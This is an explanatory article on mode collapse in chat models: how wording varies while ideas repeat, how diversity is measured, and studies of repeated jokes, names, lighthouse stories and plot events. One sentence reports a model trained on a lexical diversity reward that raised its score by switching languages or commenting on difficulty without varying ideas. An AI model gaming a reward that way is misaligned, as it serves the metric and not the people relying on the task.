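# Varied wording, repeated ideas: what prompted diversity in chat models shows

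## How outputs can differ in wording but share an idea

Chat models are language models that developers train to answer requests. Many requests have more than one good answer, such as a request for a story, a joke, a name for a horse, or a way to prove a theorem. When a chat model gets such a request repeatedly, the wording usually changes, but a few plots, jokes, names or methods keep coming back. Researchers call this pattern *mode collapse*, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. They disagree about how severe it is, what causes it, and whether the missing variety is gone or just hard to bring out.

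*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a prompt meant to restore variety, compares three responses to a request for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye." In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam tries to work out what happened. The other details differ. In one story, Elara leaves behind a favorite mug and a worn copy of *Wuthering Heights*. In another, she leaves lipstick on a coffee mug and a note on the fridge. In the third, she leaves a book with the bookmark between pages 107 and 108, and Liam looks for her in the community garden.

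The three Elara stories are worded differently, but Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, would call them *functionally equivalent*, meaning that someone who has seen one would gain little from another. On their definition, a retelling with the same plot and new character names counts as the same story, and they trained a classifier to make that judgment. The Elara stories have *surface diversity*, which is variation in words, phrasing or layout, but almost no *idea-level diversity*, which is variation in the plot, the joke, the chosen item or the solution strategy. *Idea-level collapse* occurs when many outputs share a few ideas although many valid ones exist.

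### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A *base model* has learned these probabilities only by predicting text. *Post-training* turns it into a chat model, typically through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on a score.

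*Sampling temperature* is applied when text is generated and doesn't change the model itself. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 makes them 0.75 and 0.25. A high temperature produces more varied text, but it acts on one token at a time rather than directly on larger choices such as the plot.

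Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had a model finish a story in which John smells burning, sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At temperature 0.25, four of the five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1 the endings varied, but one of them was "It turned out to be a mechanic." They concluded that temperature mostly changes form and has little effect on meaning. They inferred this indirectly, because measures based on word overlap followed temperature more closely than human ratings of diversity did. Their models were small ones from 2019, but a high temperature alone still does not guarantee new ideas.

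### Three levels of measurement

Lexical measures take the least compute. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and *distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. A score of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice.

Counting distinct n-grams (short word sequences) can make paraphrases look varied even when they share an idea. Tevet and Berant had crowdworkers write five replies to a prompt with content as different as possible, then pick one reply and rephrase it five times. Asked "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a worker might write "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" in the first set, and five ways of saying "not much" in the second. On one of their three tasks, completing a three-word opening, distinct n-grams had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with whether a set was varied in content, compared with 0.78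 for human ratings. The n-gram measure correlated at 0.91 with sampling temperature.

Longer n-grams do not help because, as *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes, they become nearly unique in open-ended text and reflect phrasing more than substance. A growing vocabulary is also weak evidence of varied ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models in long exchanges with one another kept adding new words, faster than random draws from their own word frequencies would have, even as the content converged. A model trained to increase a lexical score can also learn to raise that score without varying its ideas. In an experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a reward for unusual four-word sequences often led the model to switch languages or remark on how hard the problem was.

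Low scores for variety in wording can also be misleading. Ten sentences of the form "You rolled a 14" may report ten different numbers, even though they share nearly all their words.

*Semantic* measures try to get past the words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A common diversity score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

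D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here K is the number of outputs, eᵢ is the vector of the i-th output, and the sum runs over each pair once.

Variety in wording and variety in ideas can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model family, through its training stages. On a story-writing task, a length-corrected relative of distinct-n rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one of the chat models, while the embedding score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The embedding score suggests that post-training removed almost two thirds of the stories' variety, even though it would appear to have more than tripled that variety if judged by the first score alone.

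Embeddings also mislead, because they register everything two texts have in common, including topic, length, format and tone as well as the idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to unrelated prompts had a median cosine of about 0.11. Answers to the *same* prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the ideas were told apart. Two answers with a cosine of 0.7 therefore look like near-repetitions but may express different ideas.

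Embeddings have particular trouble picking out plot. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify which of two stories is closer to a third. In its example, Anna loses her purse, cannot find it, and gets it back from Dan. Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself after an hour. Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it with a magnet and returns it. The ring story is closer to Anna's because a stranger returns the lost item in both, although a purse is more like a backpack than like a ring. A small general-purpose embedding model picked the closer story 58.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best of 27 embedding entries reached 72%. The organizers kept only cases on which two language models disagreed, so these figures understate how well embeddings do on easy pairs. But pairs that share a plot and little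 else are the ones that matter for idea-level collapse.

That leaves the direct approach: read each output, label its idea, and count. The reader can be a person or another language model. A plain count of labels treats an idea that turns up once like one that turns up every other time, so researchers often use the *entropy* of the labels instead:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of outputs with label i. Entropy is zero when every output has the same label and ln k when k labels are equally common. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for instance, labels stories that begin "Once upon a time" and takes the entropy of the labels. The exponential of the entropy is the *effective number* of ideas: how many equally common ideas would be as varied as the mixture at hand.

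### Ten stories, three ideas

Suppose a chat model writes ten stories with the following (invented) openings.

| Opening | Idea |
|---|---|
| Every night Tomas climbed the stairs to light the lamp. | Lighthouse keeper |
| No letter had reached Ines's tower since the supply boat sank. | Lighthouse keeper |
| Nobody had come to relieve the old keeper since March. | Lighthouse keeper |
| When fog rolled in, Ruth wound the great lens by hand. | Lighthouse keeper |
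| Forty winters alone on the rock had taught Aldo patience. | Lighthouse keeper |
| A ship's horn sounded, and Wen ran for the beacon. | Lighthouse keeper |
| Trimming wicks bored Petra, though ships depended on it. | Lighthouse keeper |
| Under the shop window, Otto repaired his ninth watch that day. | Clockmaker |
| Brass gears covered Lena's bench like fallen leaves. | Clockmaker |
| The bus to the coast broke down outside a melon farm. | Something else |

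*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that just over half of 20,000 stories from four current chat models contain the word "lighthouse", and that clockmakers are among the recurring trades.

The ten story openings contain 101 words, 85 of them different, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.84. They contain 91 two-word sequences, none of which occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 1.00, the maximum. By these lexical measures the openings are almost as varied as possible, though full-length stories would score somewhat lower because phrases like "in the" would recur.

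There are three ideas, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

and the effective number is e^0.80, or about 2.2. Ten stories with ten different ideas would have scored 2.30 nats and an effective number of 10.

The embedding score falls somewhere in between and is hard to interpret. Ten stories make 45 pairs, of which 22 share an idea (21 lighthouse pairs and one clockmaker pair) and 23 do not. If the different-idea pairs have a cosine of 0.70, in line with Schaeffer and colleagues, and the same-idea pairs average 0.85, a figure chosen only for illustration, then D is about 0.23. Ten stories on one idea would have scored 0.15, and ten on ten ideas 0.30. Total collapse and total variety are therefore only 0.15 apart, and a change of embedding model or typical story length could easily shift the score by a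 good part of that.

Idea labels are the best of the three for this question, but they are not neutral either, because the result depends heavily on how finely the labeler divides the ideas. Four of the lighthouse openings are about the keeper's work and three are about isolation. A labeler who split these seven into two ideas would have four ideas in total, with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the effective number would rise from 2.2 to 3.6 although the stories were the same. Readers do not agree on such divisions. When Hatzel and colleagues asked annotators which of two stories was closer to a third, agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and two teams that repeated the test got almost the same figure. The cases were deliberately hard, and comparing stories is not quite the same task as naming their ideas, but the results do suggest that small differences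 in idea counts deserve little weight.

Another weakness of the effective number is that very different mixtures can share one value. An effective number of 3 fits three ideas with a third of the outputs each, but also one idea with 80% of the outputs and twenty others with 1% each. A user who asks twice will probably get two different ideas in the first case and the same idea in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore report the share of the most common idea alongside the effective number. Their data also show that the effective number depends heavily on what counts as one answer. Among 750 metaphors for time, it was 6.23 when they counted every comparison in responses that offered several, and 1.86 when they kept only the responses that settled on one.

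### One conversation or many

Everything so far applies whether the ten stories came from ten separate conversations or from one in which the user kept asking for more. But the same labels would mean different things in the two cases.

In *independent sampling*, each request is made in a separate conversation, so no answer can influence another. The share of lighthouse stories then estimates the probability that the next person to make the request will get one. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, so the number of different ideas shows how much variety one user can get by asking repeatedly. A model may do well on one measure and badly on the other. If two users each ask for five stories and both get a keeper, a clockmaker, a baker, a librarian and a sailor, each has a varied list, but the two lists together contain only five ideas.

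*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) separates fixation, the pull of earlier ideas on later ones, from overlap between sessions by looking at the first idea from each person or model session. Fixation cannot affect a first idea, so any overlap among first ideas is overlap between sessions. The first ideas from groups of ten people covered 14.29 categories on average (one idea can belong to several), while those from groups of ten sessions with the default model covered 8.71.

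The main ways of asking differ on exactly this point.

| Way of asking | Example | Earlier answers in context? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | "Tell me a joke about coffee," in separate conversations | No |
| Instruction to be original | The same request plus "avoid clichés" | No |
| List | "Tell me five jokes about coffee" | Yes, within the list |
| In-context regeneration | "Tell me a different one" | Yes |
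| List with probabilities (*Verbalized Sampling*) | "Tell me five jokes about coffee, each with its probability" | Yes, within the list |

Telling a model to be original changes what it is likely to write, but each conversation still starts with no record of the others. The instruction can therefore shift every user's answer from the model's most likely idea to its second most likely, making each answer less hackneyed without making the collection more varied.

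Comparing lists raises a different problem because five answers from one call are not five independent draws, and a score over several lists mixes variety within each list with variety between them. In one of their tests, Zhang, Yu and colleagues collect 100 answers per question, twenty per call, and score them together. This is a sensible way to measure how many valid answers a method reaches in total, but it cannot show whether a second user would see any answers the first had not.

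### Lost, suppressed or never present

Suppose the model that wrote the ten openings keeps producing lighthouses and clockmakers in the same proportions, however often people ask. This narrow range of ideas could have arisen in three quite different ways.

The base model may never have had the variety. If so, post-training didn't remove it, and the base model's stories should cluster around as few ideas as the chat model's. The comparison has to leave out broken and off-topic outputs, because a base model can look varied by making many kinds of mistakes. Hamilton and Mimno found "lighthouse" about 3,000 times per million words in the chat models' stories and fewer than 5 times per million in the web fiction used to train Olmo 3. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the model repeats what was common in its training text. But a word's frequency in the training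 text doesn't show how often an idea appears in a base model's stories, and measuring that requires samples from the base model.

If the base model did have the variety, post-training may have destroyed it. *Lost capability* is variety that no prompt, sampling setting or small change to the model can bring back. If that is what happened, the base model should have many usable ideas, and the chat model should still produce few with every way of asking in the table, higher temperatures, thousands of samples or a little further training.

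Another possibility is *suppressed capability*, meaning that the model can still produce varied outputs but rarely does when asked in the usual way. If so, the chat model's outputs should be narrow under a direct request and much broader under some other request, or after a small adjustment to its weights, with no collapse in quality.

The claim that a chat model has lost this variety is easier to refute than to prove. A single prompt that brings back good, varied stories refutes it, but no number of failed prompts can prove it, since the next one might work. Failure to see an idea in a sample is even weaker evidence of loss. If one story in a thousand is about a melon farm, a sample of 100 stories will miss it about 90% of the time, and it takes roughly 3,000 stories to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The standard formula for token probabilities never yields an exact zero,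 so at temperature 1, with no cutoff on rare tokens, every possible story has some chance of appearing. "Lost" therefore has to mean out of reach in practice, and the strength of a claim of loss depends on how many methods researchers tried and which ones.

Published conclusions differ on whether diversity is suppressed or lost. Zhang, Yu and colleagues hold that models keep much of their diversity after post-training and that prompts can draw it out, which is the suppressed reading. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety did not return when a reasoning model answered without its written reasoning. They concluded that the collapse lies in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone. That is close to the lost reading, but a collapse in the weights also fits the suppressed reading, because the weights set every probability the model has, including the low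 probability of a suppressed idea. Turning off written reasoning is also only one intervention, and its failure is weak evidence about whether asking for a list would work.

When a prompt produces varied ideas, we need to check whether they came from the model or the user. If a user asks for a story about a melon farm and gets one, the melon farm was the user's idea. The same is true, though less obvious, when a prompt names an unusual profession or a distant country for each new story. A prompt recovers suppressed variety only if the new ideas come from the model and the request would have been the same whatever ideas came back.

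## Counting repeated jokes, names and story settings

The simplest test for repetition is to make the same request many times, each time in a separate conversation, and count how often each answer recurs. Counting doesn't require an embedding model, and anyone can check the result by reading the outputs. It does require a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy enough to write for puns but much harder for story plots.

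### A thousand requests for a joke

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times between January 22 and 31, 2023, when the service ran on GPT-3.5. They used ten wordings, including "I would love to hear a joke," and opened a new chat each time. One wording, "do you know any good jokes?", drew several jokes in one reply, which brought the total to 1,008. Otherwise the wording made no noticeable difference.

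They then merged the responses in stages. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and stripping opening remarks and stray formatting left 128. Finally they grouped different versions of the same pun. A bicycle that fell over and a bicycle that couldn't stand up by itself counted as one joke, since both were "two-tired." The 25 most frequent jokes covered just over 90% of the responses. (The paper puts the number at 917 in one place and 909 in another, and the counts in its own list add up to 920, but the percentage hardly changes.)

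The scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field came up 140 times, the tomato that saw the salad dressing 122 times, the math book with too many problems 121 times, and the atoms that make up everything 119 times. Those four jokes make up half of the responses. The alligator in a vest (an investigator), last on the list, came up five times. The effective number of jokes is about 15 counting only the 25 listed, and about 23 if every leftover response is treated as a separate joke. That is very little variety for a genre with many thousands of examples. Most pairs of users would not have noticed, because two people who each asked for one joke would have heard the same one only about one time in thirteen.

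About half of the remaining responses were altered versions of the top jokes. A duck replaced the chicken that crosses the playground to get to the other slide, and a physics book replaced the math book. Some versions combined two jokes. In one known joke, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in another, a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly. Twice, ChatGPT had the man put his money in the blender to make time fly, which doesn't work as a joke.

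Jentzsch and Kersting had suspected that the developers might have given the system a fixed list of jokes. They changed their minds because jokes picked at random from a list should have appeared about equally often, and a list would not produce failed blends of jokes. All 25 jokes already existed and can be found word for word with an ordinary web search. They thought the model had most likely memorized them in training, but could not check without access to the model or its data.

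The study has no human comparison. Jentzsch and Kersting remark that people mostly retell jokes they have heard, and someone who says "tell me a joke" hasn't asked for a new one. When they asked for something more specific, such as a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT told jokes that weren't on the list of 25. One was about a pessimistic algorithm with a negative bias, another was about a neural network in therapy for overfitting, and repeating the request brought different jokes. The jokes were weak, nearly all had the same question-and-answer form, and the user had supplied the topic. Still, they show that the model could produce jokes other than the 25 it told by default.

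No one appears to have published a repeat of this count on a model from 2025 or 2026, and the evidence that exists is anecdotal. In an informal test, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, three models from early 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) were each asked once for a funny joke, and all three told the one about atoms. When each model told five more, the only overlap was a joke about skeletons who don't have the guts to fight. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to the same request from a conventionally fine-tuned model. Four are about a chicken at a séance and three are about atoms. The paper uses these answers as a contrast to its own training method, so they may not be typical. The atom, skeleton and séance jokes were all on the 2023 list, so models still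 tell some of the same jokes, but it is unknown whether 25 jokes would still cover 90% of a thousand requests.

### Names

Names are the easiest thing to count in fiction. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites a test that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 100 independent requests per profession, to name a character in various professions. It named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counts characters in batches of 200 stories. In the most repetitive models, the leading names went to 30 to 75 characters per batch. With one of the paper's countermeasures, they went to 3 to 13.

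A tenfold drop in a name's frequency doesn't necessarily mean the stories are more varied, because a story with the same plot and a new hero is still functionally equivalent to the old one. Conversely, two characters named Elara might have nothing else in common. Name counts are good evidence that a model's choices are concentrated, but they don't reliably indicate how many different ideas its stories contain.

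### Twenty thousand stories

In the lighthouse study mentioned earlier, Hamilton and Mimno counted settings and professions as well as names. They used four small, inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. They gave each model five requests, all minor variants of "Write a story," 1,000 times each, which produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

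The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4-nano, copy out every character's first name, every setting and every profession from each story. They checked that the copied words occurred in the text and split phrases into single words. For each story, they kept only the word in each category that was most frequent across the whole collection. They then dropped incoherent words and words that fewer than half of the models had used, which left 663 words, made up of 247 settings, 71 names and 345 professions. Finally, they separated a small group of very common words from the rest using changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding where a series shifts abruptly.

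That left 11 "core" words. Three are names: Elias (in 26.5% of stories), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). Seven are professions, with "keeper" in 48.1% of stories and clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor in 2% to 7% each. The only location is "lighthouse," at 51.2%. At least one core word appears in 88.3% of the stories, and adding the next 50 words raises that share to 98%.

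The 88.3% is partly a product of the method, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these same stories. The 11 most common names, jobs and places in any collection will appear in a fair share of its stories. Their count of the same words in 272,600 stories posted to r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, is a better guide to how unusual the pattern is. "Lighthouse" appears in 0.09% of those stories and "Elias" in 0.02%. At most 1.4% contain any of the 11 words, which would be the total if no story contained two of them. This comparison isn't quite fair either, since each Reddit story answers a specific prompt and few of those prompts would have suited a story about a lighthouse. Nobody has collected a proper baseline, which would be stories from thousands of people asked to write one with no further direction.

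The pooled percentages also hide large differences between models. These are the rates per million words:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

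Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Gemini wrote a quarter of the stories, so if it used Elias nearly every time, that alone would roughly account for the name's 26.5% figure. The lighthouse, by contrast, is common in stories from all four models.

Stories that share words don't necessarily share a plot. In the example that Hamilton and Mimno print, Elias's lighthouse signals to the stars, and he tends a sphere of captured nebula instead of a lamp. The study would count this story together with one about a keeper who rescues a drowning sailor. But some of the overlap clearly goes beyond vocabulary. Of Claude's stories, 56% have the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret," which at least suggests a common premise, and 49.1% of all the stories combine a name, a profession and a location from the list of 61 words. The study didn't count plots, but the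 number of distinct ones is probably small.

The prompt "Write a story" sets no subject and doesn't ask for variety. A lighthouse appearing half the time is therefore evidence of a strong default, but it doesn't show what the same model would do if asked for a setting it had never used. Hamilton and Mimno report in footnotes that larger models and more complex prompts gave similar results, but give no figures for either.

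People have defaults too, though apparently weaker ones. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", repeating each request eight times per model. For 20 of the categories, earlier psychological studies had recorded people's first answers. In those categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average, compared with 36% of the people's. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the people's. The people, American undergraduates around 2004, were listing as many examples as they could, but this difference in procedure seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

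### Where the lighthouse comes from

The names, like lighthouses, are rare in the web fiction used to train Olmo 3, whose developers have published its training data. "Elias" occurs 4.0 times per million words in that fiction and 2.7 times per million in the 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021 that Hamilton and Mimno used for comparison. In the generated stories, it occurs 2,428 times per million.

The post-training data comes closer, but not by much. A classifier that Hamilton and Mimno trained to recognize fiction picked out 78,958 stories there, in which "Elias" occurs 52.7 times per million words and "lighthouse" 10.1 times. Only 3,053 of those stories, just under 4%, contain any core word. (On test passages, about a quarter of what the classifier marked as fiction was something else, so the real number of stories is probably lower.)

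Core words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Stories derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, make up most of the total, and only 2.6% of them contain core words. The rate is 20.4% in one dataset that trains models to follow several constraints at once.

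Hamilton and Mimno infer that small datasets, amplified by powerful training algorithms, can have a disproportionate effect on what a model writes. That may be right, but they measured only the training data. They did not retrain Olmo without the 3,053 stories, or sample stories after each stage to see when the lighthouses appeared. The higher rates in the later stages are also weaker evidence than they seem. Supervised fine-tuning still contains about two thirds of the core stories, because it has many more stories overall. In preference training, the model learns from the difference between an accepted answer and a rejected one, and Hamilton and Mimno examined only the accepted answers. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, this training does not push the model toward lighthouses. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored on answers it writes itself, so the stories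 in the dataset may not resemble the ones that earned a reward.

Another, simpler explanation, which the overall rates can't rule out, is that the model responds to "Write a story" by copying the answers to similarly open-ended requests in its training data. Most requests for stories in real conversations are specific. The topics that Hamilton and Mimno found in the post-training stories include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and a request for a story about a cartoon character is unlikely to produce a lighthouse keeper. If the data contains only a few hundred open-ended requests and many of the answers feature lighthouses, the model could be copying those answers even though lighthouses are rare in the data as a whole. Hamilton and Mimno don't report the rate for open-ended requests separately.

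The names suggest that the data does have some direct influence. Elara is the most common of the three in both the post-training stories and Olmo's own, followed by Elias and then Mara. Among the professions, though, "mayor" is almost three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training stories, while Olmo uses "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor."

Parikh found a similar puzzle with single words. Asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, although 112 of their 122 different answers are more common in ordinary text. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used for Olmo's supervised fine-tuning. In some of those examples, however, a simulated tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model never said "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. The word made up 14% of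 answers after supervised fine-tuning, then 7% and 2% after the two later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning. Parikh calls the link to the data correlational, and two smaller models never produced the word at any stage. Still, the case shows that a word can be rare in a dataset overall and yet be the usual answer to one kind of request. It also shows that the later training stages don't always strengthen a default.

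Hamilton and Mimno noticed that many of the stories in the post-training data involve copyrighted characters, crude humor or adult content, none of which Olmo usually produces. They speculate that alignment training steers models away from such material and toward the "safest" stories available, which are the ones about lighthouse keepers. They did not test this idea and leave it to future work. It would explain the lack of fan fiction, but not why the model chooses a lighthouse over a bakery or a school, which are just as safe.

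### Repeated plot events

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, counted plot events instead of words. Their opening example is a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and sampled 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Most such scenes would have a helpful policeman, so the repeated second left is more telling than his helpfulness. Nothing in the scene favors left over right, or the second turning over the third.

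To measure this kind of repetition, they divided each story into segments of 30 or 50 words. Suppose we want to know how predictable segment i is. The model gets the story up to some earlier segment j and writes 20 new continuations from there. GPT-4 then judges, for each continuation, whether it contains a plot event similar to segment i, disregarding names and minor details. The share that do is pᵢⱼ. Repeating this for every earlier cutting point gives the segment's *Sui Generis* score:

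SGᵢ = −[Σ λʲ ln pᵢⱼ] / [Σ λʲ]

Both sums run over j from 1 to i − 1. The constant λ is 0.9, so cuts near the beginning of the story count more. An event that the model keeps producing even when given only the first few lines gets a low score, and an event that it never produces gets a high one.

Xu and colleagues took 50 Reddit stories and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3 (an open model from Meta) write stories from the same prompts. The human stories scored significantly higher in every comparison, with a gap of more than 6 points over Llama's. Replacing Llama's continuations with GPT-4's raised the scores of Llama's stories by only 0.6 points on the summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit prompts, so the two models repeat many of each other's plot events as well as their own.

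The score seems to follow events rather than wording. When Llama paraphrased ten human stories, the stories' scores fell by only 4% on average. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgments correlated at 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.23 for n-gram diversity. The test was small, and the four judges agreed only moderately with one another.

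But the size of the gap is hard to interpret. With 20 continuations, an event that turns up once has a share of 0.05 and contributes 3.0 to the average. An event that never turns up has a share of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so the calculation needs a substitute value. The highest scores in the paper are 13.82, which is what a share of one in a million would give. A single repeat in 20 continuations can therefore lower a segment's score by almost 11 points. A gap of 6 points could arise if a little over half of the model's segments turned up once in 20 continuations and none of the human writer's did, which is much milder repetition than in the "second left" example.

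Xu and colleagues ran into this limit when they had GPT-4 build a story piece by piece, writing 100 candidates at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. With 20 continuations per cut, the finished story scored as high as human writing. With 100 continuations, it scored 3.8, 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt. One story is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-4 can produce less predictable events than it usually does, given a large enough search.

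A more basic limitation is that the score compares both human and model stories with text from a language model. A high score for a human story shows that models rarely write what that person wrote, but it doesn't show that people differ from one another, because each prompt came with only one human story.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 Reddit prompts with two human stories each, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second writer was unlikely to have reacted to the first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also wrote two stories for each prompt. Stories were compared by judging which of two had a plot closer to that of a third. For most of the analysis, GPT-5 summarized each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the summaries. This method agreed with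 human annotators 82% of the time on 100 test cases, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

When one candidate came from the same model as the reference story and the other from a different writer or model, the method usually picked the same model's story as the closer match, doing so 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's version than to another person's. These are relative judgments, so they can't show how many plots a model has. Reddit writers may also be unusually keen to stand out, and the human stories had at least 100 upvotes each. But the prompts were specific and several of the models were among the most capable available at the time, so bare requests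 or small models alone don't explain the similarity.

Thennal D K and Hatzel had planned to include the base version of Olmo 3, but dropped it because its stories were incoherent and kept missing the word limit. Their results therefore don't show whether Olmo 3 produced a wider range of plots before post-training. The joke and lighthouse counts leave the same question open for the models they covered.

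## Similarity surveys across models and the dispute over what they show

Counts of jokes and lighthouses cover one kind of request at a time. To cover many requests and dozens of models, researchers usually measure embedding similarity instead, because a program can compare millions of pairs of texts without anyone reading them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the survey behind the present dispute.

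Jiang and colleagues took harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o pick out those with more than one good answer, which left about 26,000. Of these, 58% ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles. Others ask for ideas, such as a smartwatch feature for senior citizens. For 100 of the queries, they collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and used only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability at each step. This common cutoff excludes unlikely words and may slightly reduce variety.

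For 79% of model-query pairs, the model's 50 responses to the query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from two different models to the same query averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Responses to the queries that people judged most open-ended were only slightly less similar, averaging 0.800 compared with 0.837 for the rest.

For each query, Jiang and colleagues also pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they should all have come from one if each model had its own way of answering. Jiang and colleagues use the name "Artificial Hivemind" for both the repetition within a model and the resemblance between models. They warn that people who read such text every day may come to think more alike.

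The paper's best-known figure plots 1,250 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described the responses as forming "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether *min-p sampling* would make responses less similar. This method discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. It keeps fewer alternatives when one token is much more likely than the rest, so users can raise the temperature with less risk of nonsense. With min-p, 81% of response pairs still had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. They concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

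### The time metaphors, counted again

Schaeffer and colleagues published a re-examination in September 2026. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors on twelve topics and collected 50 responses per model and topic, 9,000 in total. Jiang and colleagues also gave Schaeffer's team the original responses of 43 open-weight models, a different set from the 25 models in the time plot that answered the same query.

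The first objection is that the plot reduces embeddings with hundreds of dimensions or more to just two. The usual method is *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the vectors differ most and keeps the top two. Differences in every other direction are lost, so two groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The top two directions accounted for only 25% to 41% of the variance in the new data, depending on the topic, and 18% or 19% in the original time metaphors, depending on the embedding model.

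So the plot can't establish that there are only two groups. It doesn't establish that there are many ideas either, since a hundred rewordings of one river metaphor would also differ in many small ways. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise call the smooth decline in variance weak evidence of diversity.

The researchers then ran three standard clustering methods on the embeddings. One fits a mixture of rounded clusters to the data, another searches for dense regions, and the third links each response to its nearest neighbors and searches for breaks in the resulting network.

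| Method | New data, per topic (750 responses) | Original time metaphors (2,150) | Original time metaphors, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of clouds | 22 to 41 clusters | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| Dense regions | 6 to 17 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Network breaks | 4 to 23 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

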